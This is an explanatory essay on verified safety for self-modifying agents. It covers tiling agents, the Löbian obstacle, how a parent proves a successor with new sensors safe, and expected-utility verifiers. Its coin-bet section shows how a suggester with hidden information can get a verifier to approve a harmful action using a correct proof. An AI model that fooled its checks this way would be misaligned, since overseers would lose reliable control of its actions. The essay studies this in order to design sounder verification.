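# How agents that build successors with new sensors affect verified safety under self-modification

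## What does it mean to verify a successor that can see more than its builder?

An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents can write programs, and such an agent might write a better version of itself. An agent that builds another agent or rewrites itself is called the parent, and the resulting agent is its successor. Verified safety under self-modification is the study of when a parent could prove mathematically that its successor is safe before switching it on. A thousand good trials would be evidence about the successor, but a proof shows, from explicit assumptions, that the outcome will be acceptable whatever the successor does.

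Much of the vocabulary comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Agents tile when their own standards let them approve successors built like themselves, generation after generation. A new sensor makes this approval harder, because the successor will act on facts that its parent did not have when verifying it. The difficulty is easier to see after considering the simpler case, in which parent and successor have the same information.

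An agent can edit its own code, or it can leave itself alone and build a second machine. The theory treats these as one problem, because an agent that edits its code has in effect built a successor that replaces it. A safety rule for edits alone would also be easy to get round, since an agent barred from changing its own code could put the forbidden version on another computer. In his project description, *seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski writes that researchers usually picture the two agents as one agent at two times, and that the slightly broader question is when one intelligence can trust another. In practice the two cases differ, because a parent can watch its successor and perhaps stop it only if the parent keeps running. The proofs below assume no such supervision, so they cover both cases.

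### An agent that acts only on proof

Take, as an illustration, a controller that works the valves of a water tank. An agent of the 2013 kind has a goal G, which is a class of outcomes: for the controller, every course of events in which the tank is full by morning and the building is dry. There is also a null outcome, written ∅, the harmless default that results if the agent never acts. The valves stay shut and the tank stays as it was. The agent reasons in a fixed formal theory T, which consists of axioms about arithmetic and about the agent's surroundings, together with rules of inference. Before it takes an action a, it must find a proof in T that the action leads to G or to the null outcome:

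T ⊢ ā → (G ∨ ∅)

The sign ⊢ means "proves", ā is the statement that the agent takes action a, the arrow means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". This condition is the agent's criterion of action.

If the axioms of T are true, an agent that follows the criterion never does damage. But it may well do nothing, because an agent that finds no proofs will never act and still meet the criterion. The criterion therefore ensures safety, but other parts of the design must make the agent competent.

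The null outcome, ∅, matters once agents build other agents, because a parent can seldom prove that its successor will find something useful to do. With ∅ in the criterion, the parent needs to prove only that an idle successor is harmless. When Weaver (2013) reworked the problem in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, he left out ∅ and therefore had to assume that the parent can prove its successor will act in some way. He suggested that one might guarantee this by counting a failed exhaustive search as an acceptable outcome, which more or less reintroduces ∅.

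This agent is crude because its goal is all or nothing. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that such agents are not utility-maximisers, meaning that they do not weigh better outcomes against worse ones. The agent's proponents did not expect anyone to build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published a survey of this work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but that proof seemed the best formal model then available of how one agent can reason about another in abstract terms. It is therefore reasonable to study the model, but not to read its theorems as engineering specifications.

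### Suggester and verifier

Checking a proof is mechanical even though finding one can be extremely hard, so one design splits the agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes actions, each with a purported proof that the action meets the criterion. The verifier checks the proof line by line and passes the action to the motors only if every line follows. The suggester can be clever, opaque or badly written, because a faulty proof fails the check. When no proposal passes, the agent follows its fallback policy, which in the simplest design is to do nothing. A parent inspecting such a successor can study only the verifier and its connection to the motors. The suggester still determines which of the acceptable actions the agent takes, so it matters a great deal whether G describes what the designers wanted.

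Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is the forerunner of verified self-modification. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program while searching through proofs about its own code. It switches to a new program only when it finds a proof that switching has higher expected utility than carrying on. Until then, the current program serves as its fallback policy. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* classes it as a utility-maximiser that requires proof, whereas others only calculate.

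A verifier of this kind rejects many safe actions, and better design cannot fully fix that. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that receives the current program p and a candidate replacement q, and always halts with a yes or a no. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise, and that p scores 0. Suppose also that q runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must then either accept a q that scores no better than p or reject a q that scores higher.

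Moser and colleagues show that a randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time does no better. Neither does a search that has to find only one improvement among the proposals, even if it can read the proposer's code. They acknowledge that the ingredients are classical and that the single-gate result is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide a non-trivial property of what other programs compute. The construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and takes two comparable values, such as "safe" and "unsafe". A verifier that checks proofs errs by missing improvements, which is tolerable as long as the fallback policy is harmless.

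The same division of labour now works in practice in at least one programming language. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a language in which a running program can alter its own interpreter (the program that executes it), but only through a gate that requires a proof that the change preserves what the language did before. A person, a search procedure or a language model may write the proposal, and the proof checker Lean examines it. One change that passes lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. A change that would double every numerical result fails because no such proof exists. The gate itself can change, but only through another gate one level up.

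Amin's gate certifies a relation between a new interpreter and an old one. The 2013 agents have the harder task of proving something about the world outside the computer, such as a tank.

### How a parent approves a successor

Suppose the parent considers an action b, which is to build and switch on a successor with the same sensors, theory T and criterion of action. Like any other action, b must meet the criterion, so the parent needs a proof in T that b leads to G or to ∅. Let □φ mean "T contains a proof of φ". Assuming that it takes action b, the parent would like to argue as follows.

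1. It reads the design and finds that the motors move only on the verifier's signal, and that the verifier gives the signal only for a valid proof. So for every action a open to the successor, if the successor takes a, then □(ā → (G ∨ ∅)).
2. It finds from the same design that if the successor takes no action at all, the outcome is ∅.
3. It passes from "T contains a proof that a leads to G or ∅" to "a leads to G or ∅", for every a.
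4. It combines the cases. If the successor acts, the outcome is G or ∅ by step 3, and if it does not act, the outcome is ∅ by step 2. So b meets the criterion.

Steps 1 and 2 take a lot of careful work on hardware and code, but they hold no mystery, and step 4 is elementary logic. Step 3 looks the most innocent of all. The parent already reasons in T and acts on what it proves there, so it seems odd that it should balk at what another machine proves from the same axioms. Yet step 3 is the one that fails. (A new sensor does its damage earlier, at step 1, because the successor's proofs then start from its observations as well as from T.)

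### The Löbian obstacle

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any theory with enough arithmetic to express facts about its own proofs. Such a theory can prove "if φ has a proof in this theory, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ outright:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof uses techniques that go back to Gödel to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ". Suppose L has a proof. Then T proves "if L has a proof, then φ", and T also proves that L has a proof, so T proves φ. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that if L has a proof, then φ has a proof. The premise is that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. Combining the two, T proves that if L has a proof, then φ. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T then also proves that L has a proof, and therefore proves φ.

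Let φ be the sentence that flooding the building leads to G or ∅. If T supported step 3 for φ, T would prove φ, which would make flooding the building acceptable. The same holds for every other action the successor could take, so the criterion of action would exclude nothing. A consistent theory cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, a difficulty Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle.

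Weaver describes a milder case in which a machine builds an assistant whose only job is to prove theorems in the system that the machine itself uses. The assistant reports a proof of the very sentence that would license an action. The machine still may not act, because it has learned only that the sentence is provable and can't conclude from this that the sentence is true. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. One fix is to let "A has a proof" license whatever A licenses. But the machine might instead prove "either A is true or A has a proof", which surely ought to be enough, and neither license covers that.

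Delegation is even harder, because the parent must endorse in advance every judgement the successor might make. Weaver notes that one can return to the easier case by letting the successor advise but not act. That gives up much of the benefit of a successor, especially any advantage in speed.

A parent can avoid this obstacle by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor, but then each generation seems to need a weaker theory than the last. Let T₁ be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. A parent that reasons in T₁ can carry out step 3 for a successor that reasons in T, but it would need a still stronger theory, T₂, to do so for a successor that reasons in T₁. A line that begins at T₁₀ therefore runs out after ten successors. Adding infinitely many levels at the top does not help, because the levels are indexed by ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals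 is finite. Long before the line ends, each successor can prove fewer actions acceptable than its parent could have, even though the agent set out to improve itself.

The 2013 draft gives two technical ways around this. Each constructs an endless line of agents, each able to justify the next, in which no theory falls below a fixed strength. In the first, theory number n includes the axiom that the theorems of theory n+1 are true, on condition that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. T can check the condition for each n separately but cannot prove it for all n at once, which blocks Löb's argument. However, the theory also proves that set theory is inconsistent, which is an undesirable belief for a working agent. The second uses an unspecified number that drops by one with each generation, so that every proof holds for a bounded number of steps.

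Weaver called the constructions clever but nonstandard in flavour. He offered his own, which replaces "φ is true" with "one has the right to assert φ", but said it was nonstandard too. He doubted that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution. There are also positive results for restricted environments. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on an earlier proof by Soares and Fallenstein that certain proof-based agents can license similar successors in environments about which they can prove some basic properties. It shows that causal graphs (diagrams of which variables influence which) with a specific structure are one such environment.

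Researchers have since continued to work on the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in game theory and computer science to model agents, become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves, and it proposes two replacements. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and proposes approximate trust over a bounded horizon instead.

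Even if a theory T could prove the truth of all its own theorems without penalty, that would not solve the problem of the new sensor, because the successor would still reason from a reading that T does not contain.

### Trust without prediction

The standard argument is that a parent cannot approve a more capable successor by predicting exactly what it will do. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov. If they could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played those moves and beaten him themselves. To build a player better than themselves, they had to give up knowing its moves and rely on the more abstract knowledge that the program searched for moves that lead to won positions.

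The Vingean principle, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, turns this into a requirement that a parent be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. MIRI's abstract gives the same reason in general terms, that an agent able to predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart. It adds that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of rational choice, fails to reflect the principle, which helps explain why researchers in this area turned to proofs. The four steps above respect the principle because they refer to every action the successor might take without singling one out.

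The principle conflates two kinds of ignorance. Deep Blue's programmers could see the same board as the machine but lacked the computing power to find its moves. A parent whose successor has a new gauge may have all the computing power it needs, and could perhaps list what the successor would do for each possible reading. It still would not know which of those actions will occur, because it does not have the reading and cannot work it out by thinking longer.

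A parent that could see, do and compute as much as any successor would have little reason to build one. The 2013 draft names three advantages that might make a successor worth building: better sensors, better actuators (the parts through which an agent acts on the world) or faster reactions. The tank controller might build a successor with a pressure gauge on the inlet pipe. If it builds one with a pump that its own wiring does not reach, it has to prove things about actions it could never take itself. If it builds one that can shut a valve within milliseconds of a burst, when the parent would need a minute to find the proof, it must approve in advance a decision it would be too slow to make. The gauge differs from the pump and the fast valve because the successor's proofs will rest on a premise, the gauge's reading, that the parent could not have known to be true when it gave its approval.

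## Why does a new sensor break the safety proof, and how can the proof be repaired?

Suppose the pressure gauge on the tank controller's successor has two readings, low and high. At low pressure, fully opening the inlet valve fills the tank by morning. At high pressure, the same action bursts a joint and floods the building. The theory T includes both facts, along with the fact that the gauge reads low only when the pressure is low. It includes nothing about tonight's pressure, which depends on how much water the neighbours use.

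Under the old criterion of action, the successor can open the valve only if it finds a proof in T that doing so leads to G or to the null outcome ∅. No such proof exists, because T is compatible with high pressure tonight. The valve therefore stays shut whatever the gauge reads, so the successor is safe but gains nothing from the gauge. To use the reading, it must add the reading to T as a premise. If the gauge reads low, the successor can then prove the required result in two lines.

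The extra premise breaks step 1 of the parent's argument, because the parent can now conclude from the design only that T plus the reading proves that the action leads to G or ∅. The reading does not follow from any axiom the parent can inspect, and a theorem of T plus a premise is sure to be true only when the premise is true. For example, the two-line proof that starts from "the gauge reads low" exists even when the gauge reads high.

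Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer two repairs in section 6 of their 2013 draft. The first puts the sensor reading in the statement the successor proves instead of in its premises. The second lets the successor adopt the reading as a belief, but has the parent prove beforehand that no false belief can be acquired that way. Both repairs still require inferring that a statement is true because it is provable, so neither removes the Löbian obstacle.

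### Putting the reading into the theorem

A proof that uses an extra premise converts mechanically into a proof of an "if … then" statement that does without it. If T plus the reading proves φ, then T alone proves "if the reading is so, then φ". The successor therefore loses nothing by proving the conditional statement. Let s̄ be the statement that the sensor gives reading s, and let ∧ mean "and". Under the repaired criterion of action, the successor may respond to reading s with action a only if

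T ⊢ (s̄ ∧ ā) → (G ∨ ∅)

In the tank example, the theorem is that if the gauge reads low and the successor opens the valve, the outcome is G or ∅. This was already a theorem of T before anyone installed the gauge, and the reading only determines whether it applies tonight.

The parent can now repeat its four-step argument with one more variable. In step 1, it shows from the design that for every reading s and every action a, if the sensor gives s and the successor takes a, then □((s̄ ∧ ā) → (G ∨ ∅)). Steps 2 and 3 are unchanged. In step 4, it adds that the sensor will give some reading s, so if the successor acts, both conditions of the relevant theorem hold and the outcome is G or ∅.

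The parent never needs to know the reading, but it has more hardware to inspect. The verifier must get the reading directly from the gauge, so the wire between them becomes part of the successor's trusted hardware. If the suggester could supply the reading, it could report "low" when the pressure was high, attach a valid proof and flood the building. T must also correctly describe how the gauge relates to the pipe, which is a separate matter from the logic.

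A parent could instead work out the successor's response to each possible reading in advance and check that it is acceptable. That takes two checks for the gauge, but n binary sensors have 2ⁿ possible combined readings, which is 1,024 for ten sensors and more than a billion for thirty. For a crude camera with a thousand black-or-white pixels, the number of possible images has 302 digits, and there are even more cases if the successor compares one image with the next. The parent would also have to carry out the successor's own search for every reading, which violates the Vingean principle. By contrast, the argument with "for every reading" has the same four steps for the camera as for the gauge.

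Soares works out a version of this repair in detail for agents that compare expected utilities. In his causal graphs, the successor has its own observation node with finitely many possible values, and the parent does not know which value will occur. The parent proves once, for all observations and actions, that the successor either follows its fallback policy or has a proof that its action is worth at least as much as the fallback, given what it has observed. If those proofs can be trusted, the successor does at least as well as its fallback on every observation, and so also on average. The parent does not need the probabilities for this step, because if the successor's choice is at least as good as the fallback at both low and high pressure, it is at least as good on any weighted average of the two.

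The parent must also prove that the successor's fallback policy is, on average, at least as good as its own. It must prove that its action installs the intended program, although Soares relaxes this requirement so that the parent can account for cosmic rays or hardware failures in its calculation. It must also assume that every statement of the relevant kind that the successor's theory proves is true. The theorem therefore shows that unknown observations add no further difficulty once the parent can get past the Löbian obstacle, but it does not provide a way to do so.

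Yudkowsky and Herreshoff admit that, under their conditional criterion, every added sensor lengthens what each descendant must prove. A successor with a gauge, a thermometer and a camera proves statements of the form "if the gauge reads this, the thermometer reads that, the camera shows such an image and I take action a, then G or ∅". If its own successor also has a microphone, that agent's theorems need a condition for the microphone's reading too. Observations never become beliefs under this criterion, so an agent that has monitored the pipe for a year strictly speaking believes none of its readings and must include them in its theorems as conditions.

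This burden is much smaller than that of checking each response, since a thousand pixels add a thousand conditions rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. It is also somewhat smaller than the formula suggests, because if most of the readings are irrelevant, the successor can prove the shorter statement that omits them, and the longer one follows immediately. Still, every later generation bears the burden, and this is a strange model of learning because no agent ever concludes that the pressure is low.

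### Letting the reading become a belief

The other repair allows the successor to add a reading to its beliefs and reason from it as an axiom. A fact about what T proves is then of little use to the parent, because the successor's beliefs will soon go beyond T. The parent needs a theorem, the central trust lemma, that everything the successor believes is true of the environment. This matches the ordinary idea of trust between such agents, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes as arising from a formal proof that later agents' conclusions will be true.

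To state the lemma, the parent needs a mathematical object to stand for the environment. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call it the territory and write it τ. The expression τ ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the territory. The parent then has to prove that if it builds the successor, the following holds for every sentence φ about the environment:

(τ ⊨ "the successor believes φ") → (τ ⊨ φ)

The successor is a machine in the environment and its belief is a pattern in its memory, so the belief is a fact about the territory. The lemma links this pattern to another physical fact, the state of affairs it describes. Similarly, a programmer reasons about both a variable and the pressure in a pipe when she checks that a program sets the variable to "low" only when the pressure is low.

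A sensor is sound if it adds a statement to the successor's beliefs only when the statement is true. If all the successor's sensors are sound, the parent can prove the lemma by induction over time.

1. When the parent switches the successor on, the successor has only the beliefs that the parent gave it. The parent accepts these as true.
2. Suppose that all the successor's beliefs are true at some moment. It can gain a new belief in only two ways. If it deduces the belief, the belief is true, because valid deduction never leads from truths to a falsehood. If a sensor adds the belief, the belief is true because the sensor is sound.
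3. So all its beliefs are still true at the next moment, and therefore at every later one.

Suppose the gauge now reads low and the successor opens the valve. Its criterion of action allows this only if it believes that opening the valve will lead to G or ∅. By the lemma this belief is true, so the outcome is G or ∅. The parent has not listed the possible readings, and the successor's theorems contain no string of conditions. If another sensor is added, the parent must make one more check, that the new sensor is sound.

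The induction relies on logical proof being monotonic, meaning that new facts never invalidate a validly drawn conclusion. The parent therefore does not need to know which readings have arrived or in what order. If readings are missing, even because the suggester hid them from the verifier, the successor may lack a proof and so stay idle, but the missing readings cannot make the verifier accept a bad action.

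The argument uses more mathematics than T offers, because the parent has to reason about the truth of all sentences φ at once, including sentences the successor has not yet formed. T can express "the pressure is low" and can describe that sentence as a string of symbols, but Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for every sentence of its own language. Set theory can define truth for sentences of a more limited language about a given structure, starting with the simplest sentences and building up. For example, "φ and ψ" is true in τ when both φ and ψ are true in τ, and similar clauses cover "not", "for every" and the rest. Set theory can also prove the general law used in the induction, that valid deduction preserves truth in every structure.

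Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore have the parent reason in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation in which one can formalize nearly all of ordinary mathematics. ZF seems stronger than an agent should need to trust a pressure gauge, and they would prefer a simpler mechanism, or at least a weaker set theory.

### Why each earlier generation needs a stronger theory

So far the successor has only operated valves. Suppose it will also build a successor with new sensors. It must then prove its own central trust lemma, so it too must reason in ZF, and its beliefs now include the axioms of ZF. Its parent tries to prove that all these beliefs are true. The axioms of ZF can all be true together only if they hold in some structure, called a model of ZF.

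If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that such a model exists. A theory that has a model cannot contain a contradiction, so a proof in ZF that ZF has a model would also prove that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. The parent therefore needs a stronger theory, ZF+1, which adds the axiom that ZF has a model. The agent that builds this parent needs ZF+2, which adds the axiom that ZF+1 has a model, and so on back to the first agent in the line.

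The line of successors is finite for the same reason as the earlier one that began at T₁₀. An agent that starts with ZF+10 can have ten descendants that reason in set theory, followed by an eleventh that cannot prove the lemma. This descent comes from the Löbian obstacle, not from the sensors. But if each generation is to give the next one new sensors, each must use up a level of set theory, and the founder must fix the number of generations in advance.

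Yudkowsky and Herreshoff conjecture that applying parametric polymorphism to ZF might solve the problem. This is one of the two devices they had already used to build endless lines of agents without sensors. It adds to a theory a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than zero, then whatever the theory proves is true once κ − 1 replaces κ. Every agent in the line uses the same theory, and none can work out the value of κ. A parent that reasons in this version of ZF might be able to trust a successor that reasons in it too.

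They prove that the device is consistent for an arithmetical theory, but not for ZF. They begin with κ = 0, where the new axioms have no effect and the whole theory is true of the ordinary natural numbers. They then show that if the theory is true of the natural numbers with κ = n, it is also true with κ = n + 1. This argument depends on having the natural numbers as a model. ZF describes a far larger universe of sets, so a proof for ZF would presumably need a different model to start from, and a stronger assumption to guarantee that one exists.

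The conjecture is hard to satisfy because a theory that allows an endless line of agents with new sensors has to avoid two kinds of failure. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe both in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, using a model based on formal logic in which a self-modifying agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. They find that naive approaches are either so strict that the agent cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites, or so lenient that it can put off an important task forever. The second failure is called the procrastination paradox, and it happens because each version is satisfied that a later one will do the task.

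Several constructions avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox in simpler settings. *Vingean reflection open problems* (2015), a summary written after a MIRI workshop, describes the solutions then available as "by no means satisfactory". Their success on the standard examples made it harder to see what was wrong with them. The later work nearest to the conjecture is probably a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflection in HOL, a higher-order logic used by proof-checking software, with an application to what they call model polymorphism. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers it and two other papers.

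### When the sensor shows a theorem prover's output

Suppose the successor's new sensor is a camera pointed at the screen of a theorem prover. The prover reasons in T and displays a sentence only after proving it. It displays A, the sentence that opening the valve leads to G or ∅, which would have taken the successor a week to prove. The camera is sound, so the successor correctly comes to believe that A is on the screen. It concludes that T contains a proof of A, but because of Löb's theorem it cannot go on to infer A, just as the machine with the theorem-proving assistant could not.

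Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the missing ability naturalistic trust, the ability to trust a reasoner that the agent finds in its environment. The case shows that a sound sensor and a true reading are not always enough.

The successor could still ask for the whole proof and check it, but Weaver points out that a proof may be astronomically long even when a short proof shows that it exists. An agent can face the same problem in its own reasoning when it has a procedure that would certainly produce the proof but that it could never finish running.

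In another of Weaver's cases, even unlimited time would not help. Suppose an agent can show that T proves "the valve schedule is safe on night n" for each n. It may still be unable to conclude that the schedule is safe every night. The standard counterexample uses the statement "n does not encode a proof in T that 0 = 1". T can prove in advance that it proves every instance. If n encodes no such proof, a mechanical check will confirm this. If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including this instance. But T cannot prove the statement for all n, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

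Weaver's remedy is to add the predicate "is assertible" to the theory. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Under his axioms, if A and "if A then B" are both assertible, so is B. If every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. Any true sentence is assertible, in the sense that one may infer "A is assertible" from A.

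Weaver deliberately omits the reverse inference, from "A is assertible" to A, because it would guarantee that every justification is sound, including justifications that use the inference itself. It would also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a sentence L states that L is not assertible. If L is true, then L is not assertible, because that is what it states, but L is also assertible, because all true sentences are. So L is false. If assertible sentences had to be true, L could not be assertible. But that is what L states, so L would also be true. Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle, the rule that every sentence is either true or false, because with it his axioms would make 0 = 1 assertible.

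The resulting system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The proof is an induction like the one behind the central trust lemma, but it runs over the lines of a proof instead of moments in time and uses "assertible" in place of "true". The axioms are assertible, partly because one of them states this, and the rule of deduction leads only from assertible sentences to assertible ones. Weaver then changes the criterion of action so that if A licenses an action, "A is assertible" licenses it too. In the camera example, the successor sees A on the screen, concludes that the extended theory proves A and therefore that A is assertible, and opens the valve. This approach also covers the valve schedule, because if every night's statement is assertible, so is the general one.

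A looser criterion might permit bad actions. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetical axioms are true, his system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible. Consistent axioms are not enough for this. For example, ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent is a consistent theory, but Weaver's extension of it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so every sentence would then be assertible and the new criterion would permit any action. An agent built this way therefore depends on the truth of its axioms, and a purely formal check might not detect axioms that are consistent but false.

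In all of these cases, the agent that sees the screen is still the one that acts. To let a successor act, Weaver introduces an endless list of unspecified numbers, each one less than the number before it. The parent may act if it can prove that the action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The successor's criterion uses κ₂, which is one less than κ₁, and this extra level lets the parent trust the successor. Ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one forever, so the numbers in the list are not ordinary ones, which is why Weaver calls the solution nonstandard. All the agents reason in one fixed system, so a successor with a gauge would still need one of the two repairs above.

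The published reply addresses a simpler proposal that Weaver used as his starting point. Under that proposal, the agent may act if it has proved that an action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that this is provable, and so on to any depth. Fallenstein (2013), in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, describes an objection that she and Yudkowsky both raised. If the prover on the other side of the room uses the same standard, it displays A once it has a proof of A at some depth. If it also displays the depth, the agent can use the result. If it displays only A, the agent knows that A is provable at some depth but not which one, so it cannot act, and it still does not trust a system that reasons exactly as it does.

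Fallenstein nonetheless defends this refusal. In her parable, a young mathematician believes a theorem because her thesis advisor established it, and the advisor believes it because her own advisor did. The world has no beginning, and the chain goes back forever. Each advisor has checked that the previous one reasons correctly, yet nobody has ever proved the theorem. A satisfactory solution must rule this out, so some quantity has to decrease with each step back along the chain and reach zero at someone who proved the theorem. The displayed depth is such a quantity. A prover that relies on a screen showing A with the number 1,584 must show at least 1,585 on its own screen. Unlike the tower of set theories, the scheme uses one theory throughout and loses no mathematical strength.

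The parable is in effect an informal proof that a theory which trusts itself without restriction is inconsistent. Fallenstein argues that it matters even though infinite chains of advisors do not exist, because standard mathematics can describe worlds that contain them, and a system that fails in those worlds can derive a formal contradiction from the failure. One reader suggested that everyone in the chain could accept the previous advisor's word as an axiom, provided the first advisor had proved the theorem. That works when each advisor trusts earlier ones, back to a known first advisor, but a parent agent has to trust an unlimited number of successors that do not exist yet.

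Another reader objected that a real theorem prover always has some small chance of error, which would undermine both the paradox and its solution. The reply was that a real agent would need probabilities to reason about the prover's output, but that nobody yet understood well how to assign probabilities to logical statements. Deductive logic might still be the right tool for reasoning about the prover's source code, with probability needed to connect that code to the imperfect machine that runs it. This is a fair defence of studying the logical case first. It also means that Weaver's result applies to a camera and a prover that never fail, and no physical sensor is that reliable.

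## Why can extra information defeat a guarantee about expected utility?

The agents described so far sort every outcome into acceptable and unacceptable, and they act only when a proof rules out the unacceptable ones. Few real choices allow such a proof. If the tank controller's theory T gives a 95% chance of low pressure tonight, opening the valve may well be sensible, but the valve stays shut because no proof rules out a flood. The agent could instead prove something about expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The suggester would still propose actions with proofs, and the verifier would still check every line. But a suggester that knows something the verifier doesn't could then get a harmful action approved with a correct proof.

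### Monotonic and non-monotonic reasoning

Valid deduction is monotonic, since adding facts to T never invalidates a proof from T. Probabilistic reasoning is non-monotonic, because a new fact can overturn a conclusion that the old facts supported. The controller's 95% estimate might fall to 30% when it learns that the neighbours are away and drawing no water, then rise to 99% if it learns that the water company has turned down the supply. Each estimate was reasonable given what the controller knew at the time.

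The mathematics stays monotonic. "Given only the facts in T, the chance of low pressure is 95%" remains a theorem wherever the neighbours are, but the news about them makes it the wrong theorem to act on. The problem is therefore in the step from theorem to action, which a proof checker does not examine.

Under the earlier criterion of action, a suggester that hid readings from the verifier could at worst leave the successor idle. Under a criterion based on expected utility, hiding a fact can lead the verifier to approve an action it would otherwise reject, because the estimate of expected utility may be favourable without that fact but not with it.

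### A bet on a coin

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails. The agent may take any action whose expected payoff is at least $20. The bet qualifies because its expected payoff is ½ × $50 + ½ × $10 = $30 (the draft mistakenly says $25, which also meets the threshold). If the agent then learns that the coin landed tails, the bet is worth $10 and no longer qualifies.

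Now suppose the agent gets $20 from its fallback policy, which is to decline the bet. Suppose also that the coin has already landed, and the suggester can secretly see it but the verifier cannot. The suggester proposes the bet only on tails, each time with a correct proof that a bet on a fair coin is worth $30, and the verifier passes it. On heads the suggester proposes nothing, and the agent collects its $20. The agent therefore averages ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = $15, which is less than the $20 it would get by never betting.

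If the verifier sees the coin too, it must compare the bet with the fallback given the side showing. It approves the bet when the coin shows heads, because $50 is more than the fallback's $20, and rejects it when the coin shows tails. If the suggester proposes the bet whenever the verifier would approve it, the agent averages ½ × $50 + ½ × $20 = $35.

| When the suggester proposes the bet | Average if the verifier cannot see the coin | Average if the verifier sees the coin |
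|---|---|---|
| Always | $30 | $35 |
| Only on heads | $35 | $35 |
| Only on tails | $15 | $20 |
| Never | $20 | $20 |

The best result is $35 in both columns, because a helpful suggester that can see the coin needs no help from the verifier. Letting the verifier see the coin raises the worst result from $15 to $20, which restores the guarantee that the agent does at least as well as its fallback.

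A suggester can do harm without being malicious. Suppose it proposes the bet with probability h when the coin lands heads and probability t when it lands tails. If the verifier cannot observe the coin, the agent averages 20 + 15h − 5t dollars, which is less than its $20 fallback whenever t is more than three times h. For example, a faulty suggester that proposes the bet on every tails and a quarter of heads lowers the average to $18.75.

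Bookmakers can exploit the same gap in knowledge. A standard defence of the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this defence tacitly assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor, and they question whether the bettor should be willing to accept bets from a bookmaker who knows more, since such a bookmaker can take money from anybody.

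In principle, a verifier could treat the offer itself as evidence, as a wary bettor would. Given that the suggester has proposed the bet, the chance of tails is t/(h + t), and the bet is worth (50h + 10t)/(h + t) dollars. This is below $20 exactly when t is more than three times h, so the verifier would reject the bet whenever it was harmful. But this calculation requires h and t, which describe how the suggester behaves, and the verifier was supposed to make it unnecessary to study the suggester.

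### The 2013 patch

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff patch this by forbidding the successor to act until it has observed every variable relevant to utility. The parent can then trust the successor, because the suggester can no longer hide anything relevant. In the example, the successor may not bet until its verifier has observed the coin.

They acknowledge that this requirement is demanding. The patch removes the danger of acting under uncertainty mostly by ruling out such action. An agent that can't see the coin has to turn down a bet worth $30 and take $20 instead. The tank controller would have to observe how much water the neighbours will use tonight and how badly each joint has corroded, and would stay idle if it couldn't.

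They also admit that the patch cannot handle sensors that detect effects of what the agent wants to learn about. For example, a moisture sensor under a joint responds to damp, which a leak may have caused. To learn about the leak, the agent must reason back from effect to cause, which requires a prior probability that the joint was leaking. The patched formalism cannot represent that prior, because a variable in it has no value until an observation supplies one. If the agent gave a variable the value 0.7 as a prior and a sensor later set it to 1, the theory would contain both values and prove that 0.7 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement.

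That contradiction arises from storing a changeable estimate as a permanent axiom. Conditional statements avoid it, because "the probability is 0.7 given no reading" and "the probability is 1 given this reading" can both be theorems, and the agent can act on whichever matches its evidence.

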